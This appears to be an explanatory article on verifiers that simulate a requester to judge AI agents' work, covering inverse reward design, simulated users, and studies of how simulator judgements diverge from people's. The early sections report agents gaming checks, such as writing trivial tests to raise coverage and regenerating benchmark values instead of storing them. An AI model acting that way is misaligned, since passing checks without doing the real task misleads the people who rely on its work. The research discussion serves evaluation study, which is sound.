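# Verifiers that simulate the requester to judge intent instead of the written specification

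## What does it mean to check work against intent instead of the written specification?

People who delegate work to an AI system often rely on a second system to check the result. The *requester* is the person who asks for the work and whose purposes it should serve. The *agent* is the AI system that does the work, and the *verifier* is the separate system that accepts, rejects or scores it. The verifier's verdict can determine whether the requester sees the work, and developers also use verdicts to compare and train agents.

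A verifier usually checks work against the *written specification*, which is the request and any explicit criteria as the requester or a developer wrote them, such as software tests or a grading checklist. It can instead check against the requester's *intent*, which is what they want from the work, including what they never stated. A verifier has no direct access to intent, so checking against it requires a *requester model*, which is whatever the verifier uses to predict what the requester wants or would accept. This approach is appealing because it might narrow the *intent gap*, the difference between what the requester wants and what the verifier's criteria reward.

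### How intent gets lost

Some of a requester's intent is lost when they write the request. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) compare this loss to reward hacking, in which an AI system in training raises its score on a stand-in for the true objective at the expense of that objective. They argue that the same thing happens to ordinary users of a finished product, because the prompt is a "lossy projection" of the user's intent and the agent optimises the prompt. The prompt leaves out requirements the user never stated, constraints they took for granted, and alternatives they had already considered and rejected. The last item comes from the computer scientist Peter Naur's account of the mental model behind a program. An agent with no record of those rejections can deliver something the user had ruled out. In another of their examples, an agent asked to maximise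 test coverage can satisfy the request with trivial tests that run the code without testing its logic. They argue by analogy and do not measure how much intent a typical prompt loses.

A longer request would help, but *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that it could ever be complete. Much of what people want is tacit, and they find it easier to judge a concrete result than to state the rule behind their judgement. They also work out what they want by looking at results, so a manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has processed one. In one of the paper's examples, an agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values under names. Nobody had specified that the store must keep the values it was given, and the agent achieved about six times the throughput by regenerating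 the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them.

More intent disappears when someone turns the request into criteria that a machine can check. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, illustrate this with a request to sort a list. A programmer might formalise it as "the output is in increasing order". A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that condition, and a proof checker will certify that it does. Their test set includes 182 pairs in which the formal condition does not match the English requirement, and the code passes verification in every one. (The underlying benchmark includes only mismatches with that property, so the number shows that the failure is possible and not how common it is.)

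SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software problems and automated tests grade the fixes, provides some evidence of how often this happens. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so the figure is a poor guide to what current agents can do, but it is better evidence about the tests. It probably reflects both losses, since a bug report and a test suite can both omit a project's standards for code. Customer service has a similar mismatch. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that rule-based rewards there are largely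 unrelated to quality as people perceive it.

Some tasks can avoid these losses. Krentsel and colleagues point out that a specification can state exactly what is wanted from an 8-bit adder if the only requirement is the correct sum for every pair of inputs. Open-ended requests, such as for a summary or a holiday plan, can't be specified so exactly, and a requester model looks most attractive for these.

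### The two checks in notation

To state the difference between the two checks exactly, let θ be the requester's intent, s the written specification and y the agent's output.

A specification check tests whether the work y satisfies the written specification s. It doesn't use the requester's intent θ, so if two requesters write the same specification but want different things, the same work gets the same verdict for both.

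A requester-model check starts by inferring a probability distribution over possible intents, p(θ | s, context). This is the probability that the requester's intent is θ, given what they wrote and the situation in which they wrote it. The verifier then scores the output by its expected value under that distribution:

score(y) = Σ p(θ | s, context) · u(y, θ)

Here u(y, θ) is how much the output y is worth to a requester whose intent is θ, and the sum runs over every intent that the model considers. The specification still matters, but only as evidence about θ. Bayes' rule shows how the evidence works:

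p(θ | s, context) ∝ p(s | θ, context) · p(θ | context)

The first factor on the right is the chance that someone with intent θ would write s in that context. The second is how plausible θ was before anyone read the request.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied this idea to robots. In their example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to drive over grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which Alice hadn't considered. If the robot takes the reward function literally, it drives straight through. If it treats the function as evidence of what Alice wants, it considers which true objectives would have led her to write it for the terrain she had in mind. An objective that forbids lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so what Alice wrote supports both equally. The robot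 should therefore stay uncertain about lava and plan a route that avoids it. The model assumes that a designer is more likely to write an objective if the behaviour it produces in the expected setting scores well on the true objective. A parameter, β, sets how competent a designer the robot takes Alice to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand language. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have used the word.

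*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) also gives a justification for scoring by expected value. In its model, a human and a robot share a reward that depends on a parameter θ, which only the human knows. Once the robot has to act alone and can learn nothing more about θ, its best policy is to maximise reward under the average θ in its belief. Suppose the human values paperclips with weight θ and staples with weight 1 − θ, and the robot starts out thinking that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It watches the human make two staples and no paperclips, which people in this example do only when θ is below 1/3. The robot's average estimate becomes 1/6. Making 90 staples then has an expected value of 75, against 50 for a mixed batch with 50 of each, so it makes staples. This action is best only relative to the robot's belief, and the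 theorem offers no protection if that belief is wrong.

That is where the new error comes in. Write θ* for the intent that the requester actually has. The difference between the verifier's score and the output's true value is then

score(y) − u(y, θ*) = Σ p(θ | s, context) · [u(y, θ) − u(y, θ*)]

The term for θ* is zero, so all of the error comes from the probability that the model places on other intents, multiplied by how differently those intents would value the output. This improves on a specification check because a gap in s no longer counts directly in favour of an output that exploits it. But a mistake in p can now change which output wins, as a mistake in s could before. A *modelling error* is a difference between the requester model's verdict and the verdict that the requester's intent supports. Some modelling error is unavoidable, because even a well-calibrated p gives weight to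 intents that this requester does not have. The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that the verifier judges u correctly.

Checking a learned surrogate for the requester's judgement against their past judgements can't establish that it is right. Krentsel and colleagues note that such a surrogate might match every recorded verdict and still diverge from the person's judgement on unseen cases. They regard building a faithful "human simulator" as an open challenge.

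### The lease summary

For example, a person asks an agent for "a one-page summary of this lease for my mother". The written criteria require the summary to fit on one page and give the rent, the term and the deposit. The lease also contains a large penalty for leaving early. The person did not know about the penalty when they wrote the request, but they want their mother to understand what the lease commits her to.

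The requester model correctly infers from "for my mother" that the summary should use plain language, but it also wrongly infers from it that the summary should probably reassure her. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the requester wanting to reassure her and 0.3 to the requester wanting to inform her, and the agent could submit any of three summaries. The values below are invented for illustration.

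| Summary | Meets the written criteria? | Value if the intent is to inform | Value if the intent is to reassure | Requester model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full: plain language, includes the penalty | Yes | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| Reassuring: plain language, leaves the penalty out | Yes | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| Legalistic: the lease's own wording, includes the penalty | Yes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.22 |

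The specification check passes all three summaries, so it doesn't rank them. The requester model correctly ranks the full summary above the legalistic one, but it ranks the reassuring summary first, when this requester would rank it last. The model sets that summary's score 0.49 too high, which is the 0.7 probability on the wrong intent times the 0.7 difference in the summary's value between the two intents.

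Picking at random among the summaries that pass the written criteria gives an average value of 0.6, while the requester model's choice is worth 0.3. If the model had put less than about 54% on reassurance, it would have chosen the full summary, worth 1.0. So the same design can do much better or much worse than the written criteria, depending on one number the requester never supplied.

The exit penalty is like the lava in Alice's case. The person wrote their criteria with an ordinary lease in mind, so the penalty's absence from the list is no evidence that they want it left out. A requester model that followed the approach in *Inverse Reward Design* would have stayed uncertain whether they wanted it left out.

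### Three kinds of requester model

A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the requester by replying to the agent, judging its work, or both. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds one from a programmer's recorded session with a coding agent by extracting what the person wanted, what made them accept or reject work, and what prompted each request. A *preference-learned judge* is a model trained on people's choices between outputs so that it can score new ones. In the standard form that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. *Persona conditioning* means giving a judge a description of a person and asking it to judge as that person would. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a close variant that supplies the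 person's own past verdicts, whereas most automated judges are built to match the pooled preferences of many people.

Few of these systems explicitly represent the distribution p(θ | s, context). The simulated user in *SWE-WhatIf* works from a single list of intents, and a standard preference-learned judge applies a single scoring function. In the notation above, each assigns nearly all the probability to one guess, whereas the lease verifier assigned a probability of 0.3 to the intent that turned out to be correct.

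### Where the idea comes from

Both halves of the design are older than today's language models. Stuart Russell proposed *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's objective from what they do, in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng developed it in 2000. The method assumes that the observed behaviour is at least roughly optimal and looks for a reward function that would explain it, though usually many would. The 2016 cooperative version changed the human's role from a demonstrator whom the robot watches to a partner with a reason to teach, and the 2017 work extended the inference from behaviour to written objectives.

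Simulated users come from research on spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services for booking flights. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) traces the first statistical versions to Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini in 1997. Developers wanted their systems to learn by trial and error, but they had too few recorded conversations. A typical collection held around a thousand annotated dialogues, while one system of the period had about 10<sup>87</sup> possible dialogue states. A simulated caller could supply as many conversations as training needed. The earliest model predicted each reply from the system's last turn alone, so a caller could say they were flying from New York and then ask to go to New York. Later models gave the caller a fixed goal and a memory. These simulators aimed to represent a varied population of callers,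 whereas one like the simulator in *SWE-WhatIf* follows a particular user.

Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, from the same Cambridge group, soon found a problem with the method. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, they trained flight-booking strategies with three simulated callers of increasing sophistication, then tested the strategies against callers they had not trained with. The strategy trained with the crudest caller scored 129.9 against that caller, but only 62.9 against the most sophisticated one. The best hand-written system had scored 108.2 in recorded conversations with real callers. Strategies trained with the better callers still did well against the crude one. Because these comparisons tested the learned strategies only against simulated callers, they show how much a strategy can depend on the model it trained with, but not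 how well any of the learned strategies would have worked with the public. They also show that testing a strategy against its training model had hidden this dependence.

The lease summary raises the central question about verifiers that model the requester, which is whether errors in that model reopen the gap between intent and criteria in a form that is harder to see. Anyone who reads the written criteria can see that they omit the exit penalty. The 0.7 on reassurance is harder to notice because it appears in neither the request nor the criteria, and the summary it favours reads well and meets every stated requirement.

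## How does a simulated user turn a request into a grade?

*SWE-WhatIf* builds its simulated user from a programmer's recorded session with one coding agent, to show how a different agent would have handled the same work. The simulated user has to produce what the programmer would have said to the new agent, because each original message was a response to something the first agent did. For example, if the programmer complained that the first agent had committed its changes too early, the complaint makes no sense when the new agent has not committed anything. The simulated user therefore needs the programmer's reasons as well as their words.

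### Building a requester model from a recording

Kim and colleagues store those reasons in an *intent model*, their version of the requester model. An *intent* is an outcome or a piece of information the person wanted, such as a bug fix or an explanation of why a test fails. Each intent has *criteria* for satisfying it. For example, the bug fix might have to work without skipping the failing test. An intent can also have *conditions*, which record what led the person to raise it or drop it. They may have asked for a test only after the agent added a feature, or given up on one approach after learning something new. The median session has six messages from the person and produces five intents, ten criteria and two conditions.

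Three AI agents build the intent model in turn. The drafting agent reads the whole session, labels each message (as a request, a correction or an acceptance, for instance), groups the messages into intents, and notes the evidence for every criterion and condition. The reviewing agent looks for faults in the draft, such as a criterion that requires a particular function name when other code would work equally well, or one that depends on a private online service that no replay can reach. The revising agent decides which of the reported faults are real and fixes them. The process costs about $3 per session.

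Several of the drafting rules keep the first agent's choices from being mistaken for the person's wishes. For example, a criterion can require a particular approach only if the person asked for it or explicitly accepted it. But the method also assumes that the person was happy with any outcome they didn't object to. This assumption would fail in the lease example. Someone who has never heard of the exit penalty won't complain that a summary leaves it out, so an intent model of that session would have no basis for requiring it.

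### One turn of the simulation

After each turn by the new agent, the simulator assesses the work, updates its record of the intents, and responds.

In the *assess* step, a language model reads the agent's messages, commands and results. It judges whether the agent has met the criteria for each intent the simulated user has already raised, and whether the conditions for raising or dropping intents now hold.

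Ordinary code then carries out the *update* step by fixed rules. An intent stays blocked until its conditions hold, then becomes open, meaning the simulated user may raise it. Once a condition holds, it counts as holding for the rest of the session, but a criterion can go back to unmet if the agent undoes its earlier work. If none of a raised intent's criteria change for four turns in a row, the simulated user gives up on it.

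In the *respond* step, a language model chooses which open or unfinished intents to bring up. It writes the request plainly, then rewrites it to match the person's habits, such as message length and whether they say "please". The replay ends once the agent has satisfied each intent or the simulated user has dropped or abandoned it. It also ends after seven turns without any change.

In one recorded session, a programmer wanted a command to print its help text when someone gave it an argument without a flag specifying what to explain. They wanted the change on a new branch and asked for a review. The review suggested a short hint explaining why the help text appears, and the programmer asked for the hint if it was a small change. The intent model turns these requests into four intents. The request for a review stays blocked until the command works, and the request for a hint stays blocked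 until a review suggests one.

The new agent's first attempt printed the help text even when a flag was present, so the simulated user asked for a correction. The simulated user then asked for a review using the project's own review command. The agent couldn't run that command, a problem that had not come up in the recording, so the simulated user asked it to review the changes itself. That review approved the work without suggesting a hint, so the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay with the same agent, the review suggested an explanatory message, and the simulated user asked for it. A fixed script of the programmer's messages could not have handled both replays properly.

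### The final score uses a separate judgement

The simulated user's assessments determine what it says next, not whether the agent succeeded. To grade the agent, another language model writes a list of goals from the recording alone, without seeing the intent model. A judge then marks each goal as met or not met, based on the changes to the code and the agent's messages and commands. The judge never reads the simulated user's messages, so an agent can't have a goal marked as met just by getting the simulated user to approve its work. But for results that the code can't show, such as an upload to another server, the judge accepts the agent's own report if nothing later contradicts it.

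Kim and colleagues then adjust the result for how much steering the agent needed:

burden-adjusted score = s × (n_real + 1)/(n_sim + 1)

Here s is the share of goals the agent met, n_real is the number of messages the real person sent after their opening request, and n_sim is the number the simulated user sent. If the agent met 80% of the goals, the real person sent 5 messages and the simulated user sent 7, the score is 0.8 × 6/8 = 0.6.

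Modelling errors can still affect this score. The simulated user controls which requests reach the agent, so if it omits one, the agent may miss a goal it could have met. It also controls n_sim. If two of the seven messages were for things the real person never wanted, removing them would raise the score to 0.8, provided the agent still met the same goals. A simulated user that stopped after three messages would give the same work a score of 1.2. Scores can exceed 1 because the formula rewards agents that need less steering than the original one did. In a comparison of five models on 58 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 met 65.3% of the goals but averaged 81.6 out of a nominal 100.

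The goals can be wrong as well. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) developed the goal-based grading that *SWE-WhatIf* adapts, and also applied it to the code from the original sessions. Only 73 of 93 recorded solutions passed. Some solutions were incomplete or faulty, but around 35% of the unmet goals concerned the process, such as finding the cause of a bug before editing anything, which finished code can't show. Kim and colleagues instruct their goal writer to name only end results, not steps, which should avoid much of this problem. The instruction doesn't help with wishes the person never expressed, because the goals and the intent model come from the same recording.

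### How closely the simulated user follows the real one

The validation used 89 recorded sessions. In one test, the simulator saw each conversation up to one of the person's replies and wrote its own version of that reply. A language-model judge rated how similar the two were in content and style, and Kim and colleagues converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. *SWE-WhatIf* averaged 53.2 for single replies and 44.9 for three in a row. The simulator from *SWE-Together* scored 51.3 and 40.4, even though its instructions include the person's later messages word for word. For single replies, the difference was nearly all in style, since the content scores were 49.5 and 49.0. When the researchers paraphrased the sessions and merged some messages, the two simulators scored about the same.

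This tests how well the simulator reproduces a known person rather than how well it predicts someone new, because the intent model comes from the whole recording, including the replies that the simulator is then meant to match.

It also can't show how the simulator treats an agent that behaves differently, since no real reply exists to compare with. To test this, the researchers identified the actions each person had pushed back on, then told one agent to repeat those actions and another to avoid them. A faithful simulated user should push back less on the careful agent. With *SWE-WhatIf*, the careful agent won 66.3% of the comparisons on burden-adjusted score, counting ties as half a win, where chance would give 50%. It won between 51% and 56% with the three other simulators, and none of those results was significantly better than chance.

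The researchers also checked the simulated users' messages for errors. Except for the win rate, each figure below is the percentage of replays with at least one error of that kind.

| Design of the simulated user | Careful agent's win rate | Asked for something the person never requested | Asked too early | Stayed passive where the person stepped in | Left out a request that still applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
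| Intent model | 66.3% | 52.2% | 33.1% | 5.6% | 21.3% |
| Script of recorded messages | 55.6% | 44.9% | 12.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| Terse-colleague persona | 50.6% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| Goals without a persona | 55.1% | 64.0% | 77.5% | 1.7% | 18.5% |

The first row is the best overall, but about half of its replays contain a request that the real person never made. These were often requests to paste in a list of changes, review the work or run the checks again. They are easy to overlook because a programmer could reasonably want them, and each one can lower the agent's score. A language model applied the error labels, and its agreement with one of the researchers was good but far from perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

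The scripted simulator has a different problem. When the new agent departed from the recording, no scripted message fitted, so the simulator mostly told the agent to carry on. Yet in a separate study by Wu and colleagues, four people compared real and simulated sessions and picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing. The two studies used different agents, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a simulated user can pass for a person while failing to object when the real person would have.

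Kim and colleagues also asked 16 users of coding agents to review replays of their own sessions. Each participant predicted how three agents would rank, read replays of up to three turns with the agents' names hidden, and then ranked the agents again. Participants marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Thirteen agreed that the simulated user asked for things and reacted as they would. Three said it kept insisting on something they would have let go. In one case, it kept asking for a live test after the agent had explained that it had no network access.

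After reading the replays, 14 of the 16 participants changed their ranking and 10 changed their first choice. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random choices would produce similar numbers. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so if all 16 had ranked them at random the second time, about 13 would have changed their ranking and about 11 their first choice. Fifteen participants agreed that they learned something from the replays, but the study did not check whether their new rankings served them better in later work.

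### Recordings, goals and personas

Many simulated users aren't based on a recording of a particular person. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) takes 75 coding tasks with complete written requirements and gives those requirements to a simulated user instead of to the agent. The simulated user opens with a vague request and reveals the details gradually. Its persona is an "Expert Nitpicker", the most common type of user in a collection of real coding sessions. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated customers from a profile, a goal and some background knowledge. *SWE-Journey* (2026) combines four personas drawn from real interactions with synthetic tasks.

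With a written goal, researchers know exactly what the simulated user is supposed to want. In *SWE-INTERACT*, the original benchmark's tests and checklists determine whether the work succeeds, and the simulated user's approval doesn't count. The researchers can therefore find cases where the simulated user failed to pass on a requirement, which made up about 12% of the labels they gave to failed attempts. In a replay of a real session, researchers can't find every such omission because nobody has a complete list of what the real person wanted.

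The disadvantage is that no real person made the request, so nobody can say which way of playing the requester is right, even though that choice can change an agent's results. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks with the nitpicking persona and 29.3% with a neutral one. When a different language model played the nitpicker, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30.7%. These gaps are five or six tasks out of 75, so some of the difference could be chance.

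Checking a simulated user against its own description doesn't show whether the description is accurate. *VISTA*'s automatic realism score measures whether each message is consistent with the profile, goal and knowledge in the simulator's instructions. Lu and colleagues defend this by arguing that those instructions come from real conversations or from experts in the field. But if a profile misrepresents the customer, a simulated user can follow it perfectly and still be wrong about what that customer wants.

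The results for *SWE-WhatIf* support modelling when and why a person asks for things, but they are weaker evidence on whether the content should come from recordings. The simulators with a persona or a plain goal received the same intents and criteria as *SWE-WhatIf*, taken from the same recordings, but not the conditions or the turn-by-turn record of each intent. The scripted simulator also came from recordings, and its replies were much closer to the real ones than those of the simulator with a plain goal (51.3 against 26.3 for single replies). But it was hardly any better at favouring the careful agent, with a win rate of 55.6% against 55.1%.

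Which agent suits a person can also depend on when they ask for things. GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models on the 35 tasks where no request depended on a situation coming up during the work, but fourth on the 23 tasks that included such requests. The exact positions are uncertain because each model attempted each task only once. Still, testing with a single persona that reveals everything in the same way would hide any such difference.

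### Keeping a simulated user to its goal

A simulated user may not follow even a clear written goal. In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as customers of booking and shopping services and found that the models failed to follow 10 to 40% of their goals' components. One simulator was supposed to return one item and exchange another, but it asked to return both. This kind of confusion was the most common failure in a sample of about 50 conversations, accounting for 33% of failures. Another 23% were contradictions, such as inventing credit card details when the instructions said the customer didn't have them to hand.

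*User Goal State Tracking* splits the user's goal into parts and uses a language model to update the status of each part after every turn. Tasks and requirements are marked incomplete, attempted or complete. "Attempted" means the simulated user did what it should, but the agent or the system prevented completion. Preferences, personal facts and rules of behaviour are marked aligned or misaligned. The simulator receives the current statuses before it writes its next message.

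Goal tracking mainly checks whether the simulated user is still behaving as instructed, whereas the similar-looking record in *SWE-WhatIf* tracks whether the agent has done what the person wanted. Showing simulators the list improved average success by up to 5.4 percentage points, although one model got 9 points worse on one of the benchmarks. Training smaller models to do the tracking themselves, and rewarding them for staying on goal, raised the gain to as much as 14.1 points. The models were fairly small by current standards, so newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

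Human annotators agreed with 85.7% of the automatic status labels overall, but with only 72.7% of the labels for rules of behaviour, such as "reveal little about yourself". The simulators also had the most trouble following these rules. Goal tracking makes a simulator more faithful to its assigned intent, θ. If θ differs from the requester's actual intent, θ*, the simulator will pursue the wrong goal more consistently.

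### How much is predictable before the person replies?

A verifier that stands in for the requester has to judge work before the requester has seen it. *Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much harder this is than interpreting a reaction afterwards. The researchers sorted the messages people send to chatbots into six types of conversational move: starting a new task, amending the current one, supplying information, correcting a mistake, setting a role or tone, and accepting or continuing. Experts labelled 1,315 real messages. A language model agreed with the experts' labels 87.9% of the time when it could read the message, but only 71.4% of the time when it had to predict the move from the earlier conversation and a profile of the user.

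The 28.6% of predictions not counted in the lower figure may still have been reasonable, since a person could often have made several sensible moves at the same point. But a verifier acting for one person has to predict which move that person would have made. Corrections matter most because they are the closest thing in this data to rejecting the work. The model predicted 74% of them, and about a quarter of the corrections it predicted did not happen.

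A simulator may also fail to correct a chatbot even when told to. When Wang and colleagues instructed an existing simulator, USP, to correct the chatbot, it did so in 42% of cases, compared with 83% for the simulator they had trained to follow such instructions. Their training experiments also show that resemblance to real replies is an incomplete target. When they rewarded the simulator mainly for similarity, its messages became closer in meaning to what people had written, but it made the right type of move slightly less often, falling from 82.0% to 80.7%.

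These six categories are also much coarser than the intents in *SWE-WhatIf*. "Correcting a mistake" covers complaints about both a missing exit penalty and the font. A verifier would have to predict which of these the requester cared about, and the 71.4% figure doesn't measure that.

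## Do simulated users judge work as real users do?

Most research on simulated users tests only whether they talk like real requesters, but judging work as a requester would is a different skill. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* (Zhou et al.) measured both by giving people and language models the same customer-service tasks.

The tasks come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline bookings and retail orders. Each task gives the customer a goal and constraints, and the agent a database and company policies. Normally a language model plays the customer, and a program awards 1 if the database ends up in the expected state and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer instead. Three separate groups each worked through the 165 tasks. After each conversation, the participant answered a survey about whether the agent had completed the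 task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether they would use it again. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and compared the models' survey answers with the participants'.

### How the User-Sim Index works

The *User-Sim Index* is the average of six scores, each out of 100. Four of them compare conversational habits: style, how the customer shares information, how they seek or give clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. Software counts each habit by matching words and patterns. If a habit has rate M among simulated users and rate H among people, then

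similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H)

GPT-4o used polite wording in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a similarity of about 48.

The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, find the difference between the two rates in each band, and average those differences, weighting each band by its number of tasks. This average is the *calibration error*, and the score is 100 × (1 − calibration error). The sixth score compares survey answers. The researchers take the average difference between the model's ratings and people's, express it as a percentage of the rating scale, and subtract it from 100.

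| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (compared with each other) | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
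| Claude 3 Haiku | 22.1 | 55.7 | 72.1 | 56.9 | 85.7 | 78.3 | 61.8 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index of the 31 models, at 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people. But only one of the six scores in the index measures judgement. Claude 3 Haiku's ratings were the closest to people's of any model, yet its index is near the bottom because it talks so differently from a real customer. Someone who chose a verifier by its index would therefore pass over the model whose ratings best match people's.

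In the ratings column, a score of 74 means the model's answers differed from people's by about a quarter of the scale on average. The human score of 97.4 is harder to interpret this way, because the three groups held separate conversations and people seldom rate customer service within 3% of one another. The gap between models and people is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Generous about the experience, harsher about the task

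Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average model's. It rated the experience of the conversation higher than people did. On whether the agent felt human-like (no, partially or yes), its ratings were 1.11 points higher on a scale that spans only 2 points, so people's average answer must have been below "partially". Its ratings were also 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about using the agent again. Its overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale, or about 0.7 points out of 5. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points.

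How much these inflated ratings matter depends on how the verifier uses them. If it accepts any work that scores at least 4 out of 5, a conversation that people would have scored 3.3 will typically pass. If it only ranks one output against another, inflating both scores equally doesn't affect the ranking. But GPT-5.1 inflates its ratings more on some questions than on others, so the ranking can still change when one agent is pleasant and another is effective. Average differences also can't show whether GPT-5.1 overrated the conversations that people disliked, which are the ones a verifier most needs to rate correctly.

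The written check also matched people's judgments poorly. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received zero reward, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that received full reward. The association between the reward and people's verdicts was 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V). People's ratings for efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were nearly the same whether the reward was 0 or 1. One reason is that the reward doesn't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. When people reported that company policy had ruled out their request and the agent had explained this clearly, the conversation still got full reward 81% of the time.

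Participants may have caused some of the disagreement. They saw the chat but not the final database, so they could be satisfied with an order that the agent had recorded wrongly. They could also forget part of their instructions and report success because the agent did everything they asked, even though the database would fail the check. Later audits also found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench. So the 70.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often the written check rejects good work.

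These results also don't show whether GPT-5.1 or the written check better predicts people's verdicts. GPT-5.1's errors are average differences on rating scales, while the written check's errors are mismatched verdicts, so the two can't be compared directly.

### An easier customer

The conversations also differed. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed only those, and later said they weren't sure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number, chose a refund method, and finished in three turns.

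Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. GPT-4o changed its approach or proposed an alternative in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking, one participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested another way to proceed.

Zhou and colleagues argue that this cooperation makes the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. These success rates come from the database check, so they show that simulated customers change the outcome but don't measure satisfaction with it. Five simulators ranked in a broadly similar order with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, though no people talked to that agent.

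An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the same GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks with four different models as the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A nine-point difference is enough to change how two agents rank if their developers tested them with different simulated customers.

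### Whose behaviour does the simulator predict?

An average over all users can hide large errors for some of them. To look for such errors, Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They selected three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The levels ranged from no successes to five, so the simulated success rate across all 18 tasks was 50%.

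Agents succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, but 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Calibration error was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The gap in success grew with age, to 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But they recruited by race and dialect together, so the results can't separate the two.

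Among participants aged 18 to 34, calibration error was 18.9 in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

The simulated success rates were also inaccurate on particular tasks for Americans as a whole. They succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks that had always failed in simulation, and on 39.0% of the tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time. The method of selection probably explains part of this, because some tasks fail five times in a row by bad luck and will do better on the next attempt whoever plays the customer. Selection wouldn't explain the gap between dialects, because both groups drew from the same tasks.

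The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone was responsible in 48.9% and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the agent was responsible in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would focus on the agent's mistakes in carrying out instructions and miss many failures that start with a confused or incomplete request. The finding also makes it more plausible that, in the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants' omissions account for some of the zero-reward conversations that people called successful.

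### Telling a simulator to be more human

Describing the missing behaviour in the simulator's instructions did not help when Zhou and colleagues tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. In a persona prompt, they told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

| Habit | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
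|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite wording | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
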